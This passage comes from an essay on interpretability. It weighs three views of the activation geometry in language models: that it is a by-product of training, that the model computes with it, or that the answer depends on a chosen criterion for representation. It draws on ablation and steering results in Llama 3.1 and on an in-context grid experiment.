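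However, the by-product view is not true of all such geometry. Prieto and colleagues' small network formed a map of US cities without any co-occurrence pattern to learn from, and it could no longer give directions after the researchers removed the map. In Llama 3.1, removing the neurons that write to the number circles ruins the model's ability to add.

Others think the model **computes with the geometry**. The number circles are the best evidence for this, because researchers can trace the calculation from individual neurons to the answer. Wurgaft and colleagues' reverse search also supports it, at least near the output. If this view is right, a shape should be present at the layer and position where the model does the calculation, and points between known values should have intermediate effects when the property is continuous. The month circle does not fit the first prediction in layer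 18, and the weekday ring does not fit the second for the time of day.

A more sceptical view is that **the question has no answer until someone chooses a criterion** for representation. *Use and usability* (2026) describes a person wearing prism glasses who reaches to the left for an object that is to the right. This person's visual states carry as much information about the object as anyone else's, so information alone gives no reason to call those states mistaken. Information also doesn't settle what a state is about. Lee, Liu and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on text in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that is active for these people could stand for "doctor" or for "male", and no test on similar text can decide which.

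*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) counts a state as a representation in the stricter sense only if a system uses it, so that the system's operations depend on what the state is about. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age but don't meet this condition.

If the sceptical view is right, researchers should be able to agree on the measurements and still disagree about the conclusion, which is roughly what happened with Llama 3.1. Wurgaft and colleagues, who steered the finished answer in layer 28, conclude that the geometry is "not merely incidental". Feucht and colleagues, who studied the sum in layer 18, conclude that addition works independently of each concept's own geometry. The two groups share many members, and their results are compatible because they concern different layers.

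But we can get answers once we fix a criterion. If a model must use a property to represent it, Llama 3.1 represents the sum of 6 and 8 on its number circles but doesn't represent the time of day as a position between weekdays. The sceptical view is therefore a good reason to state the criterion, the layer and the task, but not to think that the question can't be settled.

The other two views are more compatible than they seem, because one concerns where the geometry comes from and the other concerns what later layers do with it. Training adjusts the later layers to whatever vectors they receive, so they can come to depend on an arrangement that text statistics produced. Wurgaft and colleagues tested a case in which the geometry came from text statistics and later layers depended on it. They placed arbitrary words on a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a long list of words from a random walk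 between neighbouring squares. The words aren't related this way in ordinary text, so the model could learn the grid only from which words followed which in the prompt.

The activations formed a grid that came entirely from word statistics. This grid also controlled the model's predictions. Moving an activation along one axis changed the predicted position along that axis and had little effect on the other.
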